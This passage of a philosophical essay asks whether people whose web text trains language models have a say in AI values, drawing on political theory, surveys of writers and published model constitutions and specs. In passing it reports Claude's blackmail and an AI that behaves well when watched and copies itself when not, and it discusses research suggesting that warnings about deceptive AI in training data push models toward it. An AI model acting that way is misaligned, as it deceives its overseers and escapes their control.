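Awareness means knowing that the act affects the outcome, and roughly how. This condition comes mainly from Kolodny's requirement that the opportunity for influence be informed. Lovett and Zuehl also find such a condition attractive for shared intentions, although they think it is too demanding to expect everyone in a large group to know what everyone else is doing. Suppose that a farmer goes to a shrine every evening and prays aloud that the ministry won't dam the river. Without her knowledge, the ministry has put a microphone in the shrine, and its officials listen to the recordings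 and weigh what the villagers want. The officials may do this kindly and fairly, but the farmer hasn't had a say in the decision, because they have merely overheard her. If she had known they were listening, she might have told them about the flood of twenty years ago, which she hadn't mentioned in her prayers because she assumed God remembered it.

Another condition is directedness, which means that the person aims the act at an identifiable decision or at the people who make it. This condition draws on Hirschman's description of voice as direct and van Deth's idea of a target. A shopper buys free-range eggs because she hopes to make farming kinder. She knows that supermarkets study their sales figures, and hers takes them seriously when it plans what to stock. So she means to have an influence, knows how it works, and gets a fair hearing of a sort. But she hasn't addressed any decision,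 and the supermarket can't tell her from someone who chose the eggs for their packaging. If she wrote to ask the supermarket to stop selling eggs from caged hens, and somebody considered her letter, she would have a say in that decision.

The political theorist Mary Scudder calls fair consideration of that kind uptake. James Lindley Wilson, in *Democratic Equality* (2019), similarly makes appropriate consideration of people's judgments central to political equality. Uptake doesn't require agreement. A planning committee can read an objection, think about it and approve the building anyway, and the objector will have had a say. But the objector has a say only if the committee treats the objection as a view to consider. Suppose a council invites comments on a car park, and a resident writes to argue that the town needs fewer cars. The official in charge doesn't consider her argument, but uses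 the letters to work out which streets are most likely to sue, and moves the entrance away from hers. Her letter changed the plan, and she may even be glad of the quieter street, but she didn't have a say because nobody considered her argument.

Positive sensitivity isn't one of the four conditions because it describes the influence they apply to. If favouring an option doesn't push the result towards it at all, there is no influence to turn into a say. Having real options isn't a condition either, because a voter choosing between two dreadful candidates still has a say, although it may not be worth much.

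### How strict are the conditions?

All four conditions come in degrees. Hutter and Lorenzini say the same of the five features on their list, since, for example, the line between intentional and unintentional acts isn't always clear. Someone may write a restaurant review mainly to vent and partly in the hope that the owner will read it. People who sign a petition can have a vague or detailed idea of what happens to it afterward. A letter to a particular politician has a more specific target than a street march, and officials can read submissions with more or less care. A person who meets all the conditions weakly has a weak say, and for most purposes it's more useful to know how weak it is than to argue about whether it counts as a say.

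But each condition must be met at least to some minimal degree, because the others can't make up for one that fails completely. Even if the farmer in the shrine prayed twice as long and the ministry listened twice as carefully, she wouldn't have a say until somebody told her about the microphone.

Van Deth's reluctant voter surely had a say in the election, even though he doesn't care about politics and only wants a quiet evening. He isn't a counterexample, because intention isn't the same as motive. He marked the ballot to give a party his vote, even if he did it for the sake of his marriage. The case would be different if he had thought he was filling in a raffle form. An election makes it easy to meet all the conditions at once, because everyone knows what a ballot is for and the clerks have to count it. People who try to influence a decision in other ways have to meet the conditions without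 that help.

Directedness is probably the most disputable of the four, because van Deth counts politically motivated shopping as participation, and the egg buyer may well feel she is speaking up for hens. But participating isn't quite the same as having a say. Someone can take part in a movement for kinder farming without having a say in any particular supermarket's decision.

The conditions are generous in another way, because someone can meet all four without having a vote. A witness who testifies to get a defendant acquitted, knowing that the jury will listen and consider the evidence, meets them. But many people would say that only the jurors have a say in the verdict, because it consists of their votes. On that stricter use, a petitioner never has a say, however carefully the government reads the petition. The looser use is more favourable to web authors, who don't sit on any body that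 decides what a model should value. If web authors don't meet even the looser standard, they don't meet the stricter one either.

### What if only the effect matters?

Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady take a more permissive view in *Voice and Equality* (1995), a classic study of how Americans take part in politics. They define political participation as activity that either aims to influence what the government does or actually does so.

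If the same went for AI, anybody whose writing had shifted a model even slightly would have taken part in deciding its values. That would include novelists and forum commenters who had never heard of language models, as well as spammers and the people whose warnings about AI seem to have backfired. Branwen's claim would be true of nearly everyone who had written anything online that a developer kept for training.

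Taken literally, though, the definition covers some strange cases. A man who speeds past a school every morning until the council puts in speed bumps has influenced what the government does, but Verba, Schlozman and Brady probably wouldn't want to call this participation, let alone voice. The question hardly arises for them because they study activities such as voting, campaigning and contacting officials, nearly all of which people do on purpose. A definition that accepts either intent or effect does little harm there, and it lets survey researchers ask whether someone wrote to a senator without having to establish why. It does more harm with web text, where most of the effects may be unintended.

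Effects do matter, however. If a government responds mainly to the wealthy, that matters whether or not the wealthy intend it. Likewise, if models pick up the opinions of some groups much more than others, the groups left out have reason to complain even if nobody planned it. But their complaint would be about how models treat them, and it would be just as valid if the favoured groups had no say either.

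According to Hutter and Lorenzini, Verba and his colleagues also point out that people in power learn very little from a vote about what the voter wants, whereas a person who contacts a politician can make specific demands. A blog post can hold far more detail than a ballot, including reasons and exceptions. If developers considered such posts when deciding what a model should value, web authors might have a richer say than voters do. But if the posts only affected the model's parameters, no one would consider that detail.

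### Influence and opportunity

In *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, Wodak (2024) raises a different challenge. Most political philosophers, including Kolodny, hold that political equality means an equal opportunity for influence, so nothing is wrong if some people don't use it. The philosopher Harry Brighouse asks why it should matter if Julian, who loves politics, has more influence than Sandy, who would rather work on his psychic powers. Wodak thinks it can matter, and that equality is about the influence people actually have.

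Wodak's main example is Australia, where voting is compulsory. In 1962 the federal government gave all First Nations adults the right to vote, but exempted them from the requirement that other citizens enrol. Historians he cites say legislators wanted to avoid international embarrassment and feared a backlash if Aboriginal voters seemed to affect an election. The exemption lasted until 1983. About 95% of the electorate voted in each federal election over that period, but many scholars say turnout among First Nations citizens was significantly lower.

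The exemption didn't take any opportunity away from First Nations citizens. They could enrol and vote like anybody else, and they could also stay at home without a fine. If equality were only a matter of opportunity, they would have been the political equals of other Australians, as the interior minister of the day declared they were. Wodak finds this very hard to believe. A defender of the usual view could reply that the law was wrong because it was racist, not because it was undemocratic. But if the state had picked the exempt citizens at random, the law wouldn't have been racist, and those citizens could still complain that the state had arranged for them to have less influence than everyone else.

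Wodak argues that a state ought to treat its citizens as equal coauthors of the law, an idea he develops from Lovett and Zuehl. He compares the state to a research assistant working for two coauthors, one of whom has become discouraged and stopped sending instructions. An assistant who has to treat them as equals can't simply do what the active coauthor wants, and has to ask the silent one what she thinks.

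The two views differ on who can complain about their lack of influence on AI. If opportunity is what matters, someone who could post online but prefers gardening has no complaint. Someone without internet access does, and so does someone who writes in a language that developers filter out. If Wodak is right, the gardener may have a complaint too. The gap between a novelist with a million words online and a commenter with 10,000 would also be a problem in itself, even if both could have written as much as they liked. Wodak allows for some gaps of this sort in politics. He says that outside elections, passionate and persuasive people will have more influence than others, and equality requires the state to do less about it.

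Wodak puts actual influence before opportunity, but the influence he wants citizens to share equally is the kind they exercise in the practices that make them authors of the law, such as voting. He doesn't argue that every effect on an outcome is a contribution to authorship, so his view doesn't necessarily support Branwen's, even though web authors have actual influence. Branwen also blames the people who don't write for their silence, whereas the assistant in Wodak's example can't excuse himself by saying that the silent coauthor gave up her role, because it was his job to ask her. Wodak makes this argument only about states and their citizens. It would take a further argument to show that an AI company has a similar duty to the people whose text it uses, or to those who never wrote any.

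## Do web authors know and intend that they are shaping AI?

Whether web authors meet the conditions of intention and awareness depends largely on when they wrote and what they had heard about AI by then. Someone who reviewed a toaster in 2009 couldn't have known that the review would help train a chatbot. A reviewer today may or may not know, and a volunteer who moderates a large forum may know and wish it weren't so.

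### People who wrote before they could have known

OpenAI's GPT-3 came out in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made language models famous. Filtered text from Common Crawl made up 60% of its training mix, and all of that text came from crawls between 2016 and 2019, according to Heffernan's *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type*. Web pages often stay up for years, so those crawls must also have copied a good deal of older writing. When Meta began training on Europeans' posts in 2025, it announced that it would use all the public information on users' profiles, however old, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), from Hamburg's data protection authority. That would include an adult's public Facebook comment from 2010.

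People who wrote that long ago meet neither condition. They didn't know that their words would feed into a model, so they can't have been trying to influence its values. The toaster reviewer, for example, was only telling other shoppers about a toaster. The gap in time alone wouldn't rule them out. In *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens* (2020), Adam Lovett, one of the two philosophers behind the idea of joint authorship, imagines a country whose brilliant founder wrote a detailed constitution that nobody can change. The citizens don't govern themselves, but the founder would have known that he was making rules for people not yet born, and would have meant to.

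Suppose someone who posted a review in 2009 reads in 2026 that models learn from old reviews, and leaves hers up because she likes the idea. She makes that decision knowingly and intentionally, and it may affect models that developers train later. But it doesn't change what she intended in 2009, or give her a say in models that have already learned from the review. Late objections have a similar limit. Hamburg's data protection authority says that an objection works for future training, but that nobody can currently remove a text's influence from a model already trained on it.

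### People who write now without thinking of AI

In 2025, soon after Meta began training AI on its users' data, the European privacy group noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany (*Only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data*, 2025). About 73% had heard of the plan, but only 39% of the Facebook users remembered Meta's email about it, and 40% of the Instagram users remembered its in-app notification. Only 21% of those aged 16 to 30 recalled Meta telling them at all, compared with 48% of those over 60.

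noyb was in a legal dispute with Meta, and it wanted to show that users hadn't expected this use of their data. That gives some reason to trust the 73%, which doesn't help its case. But the figure comes from a country where the plan had been all over the news, and noyb itself suspects that the users of less prominent companies know less. In June 2026, the search company DuckDuckGo surveyed 1,944 American adults about chatbots. A majority didn't know that most services train on people's conversations by default, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026). (DuckDuckGo sells privacy, and it asked about private chats, not public posts.)

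So a large minority of people who post online, and perhaps a majority in some places, don't meet the awareness condition. The others have at least heard that AI companies use text posted online, but they may not think about this when they write.

Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, interviewed 33 writers in the United States and Canada for about an hour each. They chose novelists, poets, essayists and fan fiction writers with very different careers and opinions of AI, so the interviews show a range of views but not how common each one is. The words "audience" or "reader" came up in every interview, and the writers always meant human beings rather than AI models, even though the interviews were about AI training. One poet said they wrote to connect with other people.

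A person can know that an act will have an effect without intending that effect. A man who drives to work knows that driving wears out his tyres, but that isn't why he drives. Likewise, someone can post holiday tips on a forum because another user asked about Lisbon, while remembering from the news that AI companies collect such posts. That person meets the awareness condition, at least weakly, but not the intention condition.

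Some of the writers were glad to have had an effect. A novelist who had never used a language model told Gero's team, "I've had an influence on the way this machine thinks". The novelist found this incredible, and thought it was probably a better claim to a place in history than any encyclopedia entry. But this reaction came after the books were written, and being pleased with an effect doesn't mean having intended it. It would be different if the novelist wrote the next book partly to influence models, as a few people do.

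### People who know and object

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, use the term "reluctant data contributor" for someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if they knew about it and had the choice. They interviewed 12 people who worked as researchers, developers, activists or data workers, or in a mix of these roles. One, whom they call Sabrina, is a volunteer moderator on a platform that supplies text to language models. She is also a researcher, so she understands what happens to her work. "It's something that I know, but I'm a reluctant participant in this," she said. She thought most of her fellow moderators weren't thinking about it.

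Another interviewee, Maddie, who works in research at a non-profit, had realised that her research blogs were now training data, along with the books, Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles of many "unknowing, perhaps unwilling participants". The study can't show how many people feel as Sabrina and Maddie do, because the researchers interviewed only twelve people and recruited ones who knew more about AI than most.

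Larger surveys suggest the feeling is common, at least among professional writers. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 59% of 258 published novelists said they knew their work had been used to train language models without permission or payment, and 93% said they would probably or definitely opt out if they could. In *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*, Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025) surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors, and 79% said they wouldn't let AI companies train on their existing work even for money.

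It would be easy to put this down to a misunderstanding of how training works. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared people who should understand it with people who mostly don't. During 2025 they collected answers from 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public. They asked whether companies should be able to train on publicly available material, such as social media posts, without the explicit consent of the copyright holders. Of the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Practitioners were much more divided, with 64% against and 31% in favour, but most of them still objected. (Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people trade survey answers, so these figures may not hold for the wider population. Most respondents were European.)

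People who know they are shaping AI and object to it meet the awareness condition more fully than anyone else who isn't deliberately writing for AI, but they don't meet the intention condition. Sabrina moderates her forum for its community, and any effect her work has on a model's values is against her wishes.

Objecting is also an attempt to influence something. One novelist told Gero and colleagues about finding a book of theirs in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers had used for training. The novelist immediately emailed their agent, not expecting him to be able to do anything, and offered to join any protest. The agent replied that he had received the same email dozens of times that week. In Hirschman's terms this is voice, but it's about how companies obtain books. The novelist's email contained no view on what a model should value, and the book that influenced the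 model wasn't a protest.

### How awareness differs from consent

Ajmani and colleagues picture meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs. The lowest is being informed, which is close to what awareness requires. The next is consent, a chance to agree or refuse without coercion, and the highest is agency, the ability to shape what comes of taking part. They think each rung depends on the ones below it, so a person who agrees without understanding hasn't really consented.

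Sabrina is on the lowest rung. She can leave a community that means a lot to her or stay and let AI companies use her work, and she insists that staying shouldn't count as agreement. Sarah Gilbert, who moderates on Reddit and studies online communities, described the same dilemma in The Independent's *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. She said many users feel helpless because their only alternative is to go offline or stop contributing things that they and others value. Reddit has agreements to pass data to OpenAI and Google, and in September 2026 it still gave users no way to refuse, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ваші фото вже у базах даних*.

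Reddit does take consent seriously in one respect. *PETLP* (2025), a guide to handling social media data in AI research, quotes a rule that nobody may train a model on Reddit content "without explicit consent from Reddit". So a developer needs permission to use a commenter's words, but it's the platform's permission. Professional authors seldom have much more control. In a 2024 survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), a British organisation, only 7% of the authors who knew that their work had trained AI had given permission, as Turner reports in *How Do Authors Feel About AI Being Trained On Their Work?*

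People can also agree to a use of their work without being aware of it. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes a hypothetical start-up that asks several platforms for the pictures their users have uploaded. The users accepted the platforms' terms years ago, when they couldn't have foreseen a technology that makes new pictures out of old ones, so they may have consented on paper to something they never had in mind. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects complaints about AI from social media, includes a real example from a user who had "only just found out" that an AI company had been training on the platform's posts and comments for two years.

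People often skip the information even when it is available. Katie, one of Ajmani's interviewees, used to label data on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. She said the consent documents for some tasks are very long, and most workers just press the button because they earn nothing while reading. She didn't realise her work might serve purposes she opposed until a job asked her to tag photographs of people crossing a border.

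Neither awareness nor consent amounts to a say, and a person can have a say without having consented. Australians must vote, and those who turn up only to avoid the fine still have a say in who governs. Conversely, a patient who lets a hospital keep her spare blood for research has consented, and may understand exactly what she agreed to, but she has no say in which diseases the researchers study. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) criticizes online consent as a bare yes or no, which people give merely by not opting out. Asking for that yes or no more carefully would treat authors with more respect, but it would still only settle whether a developer may use their text, whereas a say in AI values concerns what the model should be like.

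### What an author can find out

Most professional authors don't know whether AI companies have used their work, though they have strong reason to find out. In an ALCS survey of more than 13,500 authors, 77% didn't know whether their writing had been used to train AI, according to The Bookseller's *ALCS launches AI report in parliament of 13,500 authors showing major concerns*. Of the Australians whom Liang and colleagues surveyed at the end of 2024, 13% were certain that developers had used their work and 4% were certain that they hadn't. The rest thought it was possible or unlikely, or had no idea. Lack of understanding doesn't explain their uncertainty, since 46% rated their understanding of AI training as good or very good and another 27% as moderate.

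The British novelists were much surer, and the date may explain part of the difference. The Cambridge survey ran from February to May 2025. That March, news broke that Meta had trained on books from the pirate website Library Genesis, and *The Atlantic* published a database where authors could search for their own titles. Novels are also often pirated, so more of the novelists may have had work in the database. If the database explains the difference, these novelists learned how their books had been used from journalists, much as Meta's users in Germany had learned about their posts mainly from the news.

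Coyne (2025), in *Am I in AI*, reports from a search of this kind that six of his own books appear to be in a collection that a developer used for training. The search doesn't answer his questions about whether they went into pretraining or fine-tuning, which could make a big difference to their influence, or about how much of each book survives as a single work once the developer has cut it into chunks.

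It is harder to find out whether a blog post or comment was used in training. A determined blogger can check whether Common Crawl's public archive contains her page, but not whether a particular developer kept the page or filtered it out. A commenter can learn from a platform's policies that it licenses posts to AI companies, but she can't tell whether any company trained on her comment. Gero and colleagues note some early work on detecting whether a model has trained on a given text, and they would like tools that writers could easily use.

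Authors can be aware enough that they might be shaping AI, though, without knowing whether a developer used their text. Suppose a council receives too many letters about a new bypass and announces that it will read a random half of them. A resident who hears this and writes anyway knows how her letter might feed into the decision, even if she never learns whether it was read. An author who knows that developers train on much of the public web is in roughly the same position, but she doesn't have a good idea of what her text will do if a developer uses it.

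### Is it enough to want to change people's minds?

A blogger who writes about caged hens may never have thought about language models, but she wants everyone to see that cages are cruel. Models learn from the culture, so if a model trained on her posts turns out less tolerant of cages, it seems a little pedantic to insist that she didn't intend this.

People can intend things in general terms. A farmer who puts up a sign about his bull means to warn whoever crosses the field, including hikers he never pictured. If the blogger means to persuade whoever or whatever reads her words, that intention might include a model. Gero's writers had human readers in mind, which suggests that such a broad intention is unusual. But many also accepted that other people would imitate their work and build on it in unexpected ways, which one called being a link in the creative chain. They disagreed about whether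 a model belongs in that chain, so a general intention probably covers AI for some writers and not for others.

It also matters how the influence reaches the model. The blogger's post might persuade some readers, who then argue against cages themselves, so that a later model learns from a web with more such arguments. In that case she has done what she set out to do, and the change in the model is a further result. But a model can also learn from the post directly, even if nobody ever reads it. Then she has persuaded no one. Training has only made the model slightly better at predicting her words, and it would have done the same if she had written the post as a parody of people who worry about hens. Her influence is then uncomfortably like that of the campaign that got its pedestrian crossing only because a driver who was reading about it hit a lamp post.

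If wanting the world to be kinder to hens is enough to meet the condition of intention, the blogger meets it for every law, school lesson and supermarket policy that her posts happen to affect. Intention comes in degrees, and hers would be weak in most of these cases, so this result isn't absurd. But a general intention can't make up for a lack of awareness, just as the farmer's very specific prayers at the shrine couldn't.

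A blogger who wants to persuade anyone she can, and who knows that models learn from blogs, meets both conditions to some degree. There must be a fair number of such people by now, but they probably wrote little of the web. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents in Ceron's sample were politically engaged. People argue about plenty besides politics, but much of the remainder must be product descriptions, match reports and household advice.

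### Ill-informed voters

Voters don't always know what they're doing either. Lovett gathers some of the evidence from the United States. In 1954, fewer than half of Americans could name even one branch of their government, and in 1979 fewer than a third could say correctly that President Carter wanted to cut defence spending. The political scientist Larry Bartels used a statistical simulation to estimate how each voter in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 would have voted if fully informed. The gap between actual and fully informed votes averaged about ten percentage points, compared with twenty if people had voted at random.

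Yet hardly anyone would tell these people they had no say in who became president. If a voter can have a say without knowing what the candidates stand for, it seems unfair to claim that a web author who doesn't know how training works has none.

Lovett thinks ignorance takes away some, but not all, of the value of voting. He imagines a new graduate choosing between banking and philosophy who knows only that one has something to do with money and the other with books. She does make a choice, but a less autonomous one than if she had known about the hours and the work. Voters are often in the same position. The less they know about what bears on which option fits their deepest values, such as a candidate's policy on abortion if they care about abortion, the less autonomy they gain by voting. Almost everybody knows something relevant, so almost everybody gains a little. But Lovett holds that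 a person who chooses "in complete ignorance" doesn't choose autonomously.

An author who has never heard that AI companies train on the web makes no choice about AI when she publishes, not even an ill-informed one. An American voter who can't name a branch of government may know little about the candidates, but she knows that she is voting and that the votes will decide who wins. The author doesn't know that she is contributing to AI, which puts her closer to someone who fills in a ballot without knowing it is a ballot.

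That reply doesn't work against authors who do know. But even they usually know less about the effect of their choice than a poorly informed voter does. In an ordinary two-candidate election, everyone knows that a vote for a candidate helps that candidate. An author often can't tell which way a text will shift a model's values. People who wrote about the dangers of AI presumably hoped to make it safer, but Tice's experiment suggests that they may have made it less safe. By Lovett's test, an author most needs to know whether publishing a piece will bring models closer to her values, and at present she would mostly be guessing.

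A voter also has a recognised right to cast a ballot, and officials have a duty to count it. People can have a say without such a right, as when they write to someone who has merely chosen to listen, but these rules help explain why a voter needs to know so little. They settle in advance what a mark on the paper means and what the clerks must do with it, so she doesn't have to find out. No such rules cover a blog post, which a developer can use twice or throw away without telling anyone.

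The facts about AI training have been in the newspapers for years, so one could object that authors who don't know them have chosen not to. Lovett considers the same objection about voters, who could read up on politics if they cared to. He imagines that the graduate studies both careers thoroughly and then, just before the deadline, takes a pill that wipes out everything she learned. She chose her ignorance, but she is still in a worse position to decide. He concedes that chosen ignorance takes less away from the autonomy of people's lives as a whole. This concession applies less to web authors than to voters, who could have looked up the candidates' policies, because reading the newspapers would only have told web authors how training works in general. Usually only the developer knows whether it used a particular post, and the developer probably doesn't know what effect the post had.

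## Is a published text directed at a decision about AI values?

An author can know that models learn from the web, and hope to influence AI, without directing her text at any decision about its values. To direct it at one, she has to address the decision or the people who make it, so it helps to know what decisions there are.

### Where developers decide

AI companies settle a model's values gradually. They choose the text for pretraining, write a document describing how the model should behave, and design post-training to produce that behaviour. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) explains that models pick up ways of reasoning and making choices from human writing, and that developers then choose which of these patterns to reinforce and which to set aside.

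The document is the easiest part for an outsider to find. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Carlsmith (2026), who helped to write it, says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that such documents matter more for creating and grading training data than as a list of orders for the model to read.

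Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, with writing most of the text and Joe Carlsmith with writing significant parts. Several Claude models commented on drafts and sometimes supplied first-draft text. Anthropic also thanks 17 outsiders by name for detailed comments or discussion. They include the philosopher Will MacAskill, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, a bishop, a priest, and Janus, the observer who traced the "Gwern" persona to Branwen's early writing.

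Anthropic has since held discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes might inform the constitution. One session turned to the way a mentor can serve as an outside conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool that it could call in the middle of a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments, and Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. (The company doesn't yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause.)

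Tyler Cowen, the economist who thinks of himself as writing for AI, has also advised Anthropic in person. In Marginal Revolution's *My recent visit to Anthropic* (2026), he describes a two-day session where a small group advised key decision-makers on rewriting the constitution. He urged them to borrow more from case law and to set up a board of human adjudicators that would work like an independent judiciary. Whatever effect Cowen's columns have on a model, here he was advising the people rewriting a particular document.

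OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from various departments approve the final version. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, which it gathers from forms, published critiques and exercises such as the survey of over 1,000 people in *Collective alignment* (2025).

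OpenAI released the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The spec is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI invited the public to comment on the values and the trade-offs between them. OpenAI still writes the document and sets the limits on how developers and users can direct the model.

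A web author who wants to address a decision about AI values can therefore find one, along with the people who make it. This is fairly new, as Anthropic published a constitution in 2023, in an earlier post also called *Claude's Constitution*, and OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, among other sources, so the people who drafted the declaration in the 1940s helped to shape a chatbot's values. But they had addressed governments, and Anthropic decided to use their text. The company acknowledged that the selection reflected its own choices.

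Decisions about data and post-training are harder for a text to address because outsiders see less of them. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that much of the constitution is deliberately vague, so a great deal depends on how Anthropic trains Claude to follow it. The post asks the company to publish more about that training. An author can still object to a company's filters in general, but she can't contest a decision to exclude her favourite forum from the training data if she doesn't know about it.

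### Four texts

Van Deth notes that a demonstration has a political target even if people go to it to find a partner. Similarly, an open letter has a target even if its signers mostly wanted publicity. Four texts show what passes his target test and what fails.

The first is a review complaining that a toaster burns one side of the bread. The reviewer is addressing shoppers who are deciding whether to buy the toaster, and perhaps the manufacturer, who could redesign it. A model might learn something about candour from a million such reviews, but this review isn't directed at a decision about AI.

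A novel can be about AI without being directed at a decision about AI values. Anthropic suspects that fiction about murderous machines contributed to Claude's blackmail, but a novelist who writes about a machine that murders its crew is addressing readers, who have no such decision to make. If she tells an interviewer that she wrote the book as a warning, it expresses a political aim, as a consumer boycott can, but it's still unclear what she is asking developers to do. They could respond by not building such machines, by giving them a better off switch, or by keeping novels like hers out of the training data.

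Anthropic did make a decision that bears on such novels. Its constitution describes Claude as "not the robotic AI of science fiction" and adds that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to think existing fears about AI necessarily apply to it. The novelist's book may be part of the reason Anthropic included this, but she wasn't offering the company a view on what Claude should think about itself.

If an essayist calls on parliament to ban cages for hens, she is taking part in politics by van Deth's test, but her essay is directed at a decision about farming rather than AI. The essay might affect how a model talks about farming, but she wrote it for legislators and might have made a different case to a developer. For example, she might want parliament to ban cages without wanting a chatbot to lecture people who ask for egg recipes.

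Now suppose she writes an open letter asking OpenAI to add a line about animal suffering to the Model Spec. The letter is directed at a decision about AI values because she is asking a specific company to make a specific change. This is true even if nobody at OpenAI reads the letter or replies to it.

Some published texts are directed at decisions about AI values. When Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026, it said it hoped an external community would arise to critique such documents. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues present their critique as a response to that invitation and recommend that Anthropic tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. The LessWrong post about the constitution is also clearly directed at Anthropic, though it appeared on a public forum.

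Van Deth observes that the same petition can belong to different categories in different countries. Signing one is part of the formal political process where the legislature officially accepts petitions, and an attempt to influence that process from outside where it doesn't. An open letter to an AI company has a target in either case, though it is more like an attempt to influence the process from outside, because the companies invite comments but leave the final decision to their staff.

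Some texts fall between the essay and the letter. A blogger might argue that chatbots shouldn't flatter people, without mentioning any company. Hutter and Lorenzini quote Sidney Verba and Norman Nie's 1972 definition of political participation, which covers activities "more or less directly aimed at influencing" the choice of officials or what they do. Unlike the toaster review, the blogger's post meets this condition, but only weakly. It is aimed less directly than the open letter, but developers decide how much their models flatter people.

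### Can an ordinary act acquire a target?

People sometimes use everyday behaviour for political ends, and perhaps they could use online posts in the same way. De Moor (2016), in *Lifestyle politics and the concept of political participation*, discusses people who choose what to eat, buy or ride for political reasons. On 20 April 2008, for example, about 80,000 cyclists took over the streets of Budapest to demand better conditions for cycling. Unlike an ordinary ride to work, this ride was directed at the government.

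De Moor distinguishes between direct and indirect strategies. Someone who buys local vegetables to reduce her carbon footprint uses a direct strategy, because the purchase is a small part of the change she wants. Someone who boycotts a product to make the manufacturer change its methods also uses an indirect strategy. In the United States, groups that support farmers' markets have collected evidence of the markets' success and used it to persuade policymakers.

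Van Deth classed political shopping as a way of expressing political aims, with no political target. De Moor objects that shoppers often do have targets, sometimes several, such as a company and the government. He would add to van Deth's list the question of whether an activity has more than one location or target, so that it can belong to more than one category. Another political scientist, Marc Hooghe, would leave intentions out of the definition because they are hard to establish and, in his view, irrelevant. De Moor replies that without intentions, the cyclists in Budapest would just have been cycling. This reply is weaker than it looks, because anyone watching 80,000 people block traffic and make demands could tell that they were protesting.

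There is some evidence that these distinctions are useful in practice. *From theory to practice* tested van Deth's scheme on 27 activities in a Danish survey of 9,125 people and found four types of participation that differed in setting, target and intention.

De Moor is right that a boycott can be aimed at a decision. A shopper who avoids one supermarket so that it will drop caged eggs has a target, at least weakly, even if she never writes to the manager. A shopper who only hopes to make farming kinder has no such target. Most people who post online aren't pursuing either strategy. A blogger who writes about hens partly to give models kinder text to learn from is using a direct strategy, like someone who buys local vegetables, because she adds to that text herself without asking a developer for anything.

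Her posts could have a clearer target. If a thousand bloggers wrote about hens in the same week, and told Anthropic they were doing it because they wanted Claude to take animal suffering more seriously, their action would resemble the ride through Budapest. But it would be directed at Anthropic mostly because of the message, which they could send without writing the posts.

### When influence goes the wrong way

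An open letter on a public website may also end up in a model's training data. Training only makes the letter's sentences easier for the model to predict. It doesn't treat them as proposals that the model could adopt or reject, so it makes no difference to training that the author addressed the letter to OpenAI.

This is awkward for people who write warnings, because most warnings have to describe a danger in some detail before readers can picture it and worry about it. Suppose a researcher publishes these two sentences: "A capable AI may behave well while its makers are watching, and copy itself to another computer when they aren't. We must prevent this." A model that trains on them becomes slightly better at predicting both that an AI will copy itself and that people will object. The researcher hopes the objection will influence the model more. But if the model later acts as an AI that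 nobody is watching, the description may have more influence, since it covers what an AI does in that situation.

So someone who warns of deceptive AI adds to the web's descriptions of it, and may push models towards deception. This is an inference, because although the model that Tice and colleagues trained without discussion of AI did behave better, their filter removed warnings together with novels, news and everything else on the subject. Warnings may do less harm than the rest, or even some good. Researchers could test this by removing only the warnings.

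A warning can also influence a model through people. Anthropic thanks Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for warning that AI could escape human control, among the outsiders who commented on the constitution. When he comments on a draft, its writers can tell what he fears and what he wants them to do about it, whereas a model trained on his published forecasts learns to predict the text in which he expresses those fears.

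If a text can push a model away from what its author favours, the influence isn't reliably positively sensitive, and so isn't the kind that could amount to a say. Imagine an election in which a faulty machine credits each ballot to the other candidate with probability *p*. A vote for a candidate adds one to her lead with probability 1 − *p* and takes one away with probability *p*, so on average it changes her lead by

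(1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

If *p* is 0.1, each vote is worth, on average, 0.8 of a normal one, so voters still have a say despite the faulty machine. If *p* is 0.5, a vote is worth nothing. If *p* is 0.6, each vote sets the candidate back by 0.2 of a normal vote, so her supporters would help her by not voting.

A voter who knew that the machine reversed every ballot could compensate by voting for the candidate she disliked. She can't do this if she doesn't know *p*, and authors generally don't know their equivalent of *p*. It probably differs from subject to subject and, as with Tice's stories about misaligned AI, may depend on when in training the developer uses the text.

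Some web text may not have this problem. Ceron and colleagues found that the politics of models match the politics of their training data, which suggests that opinions on the welfare state, for example, usually push models in the direction their writers would expect. People who argue about the welfare state may therefore influence models more reliably than people who warn about AI, even though those who warn about AI care far more about how models turn out.

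### Doesn't public debate work the same way?

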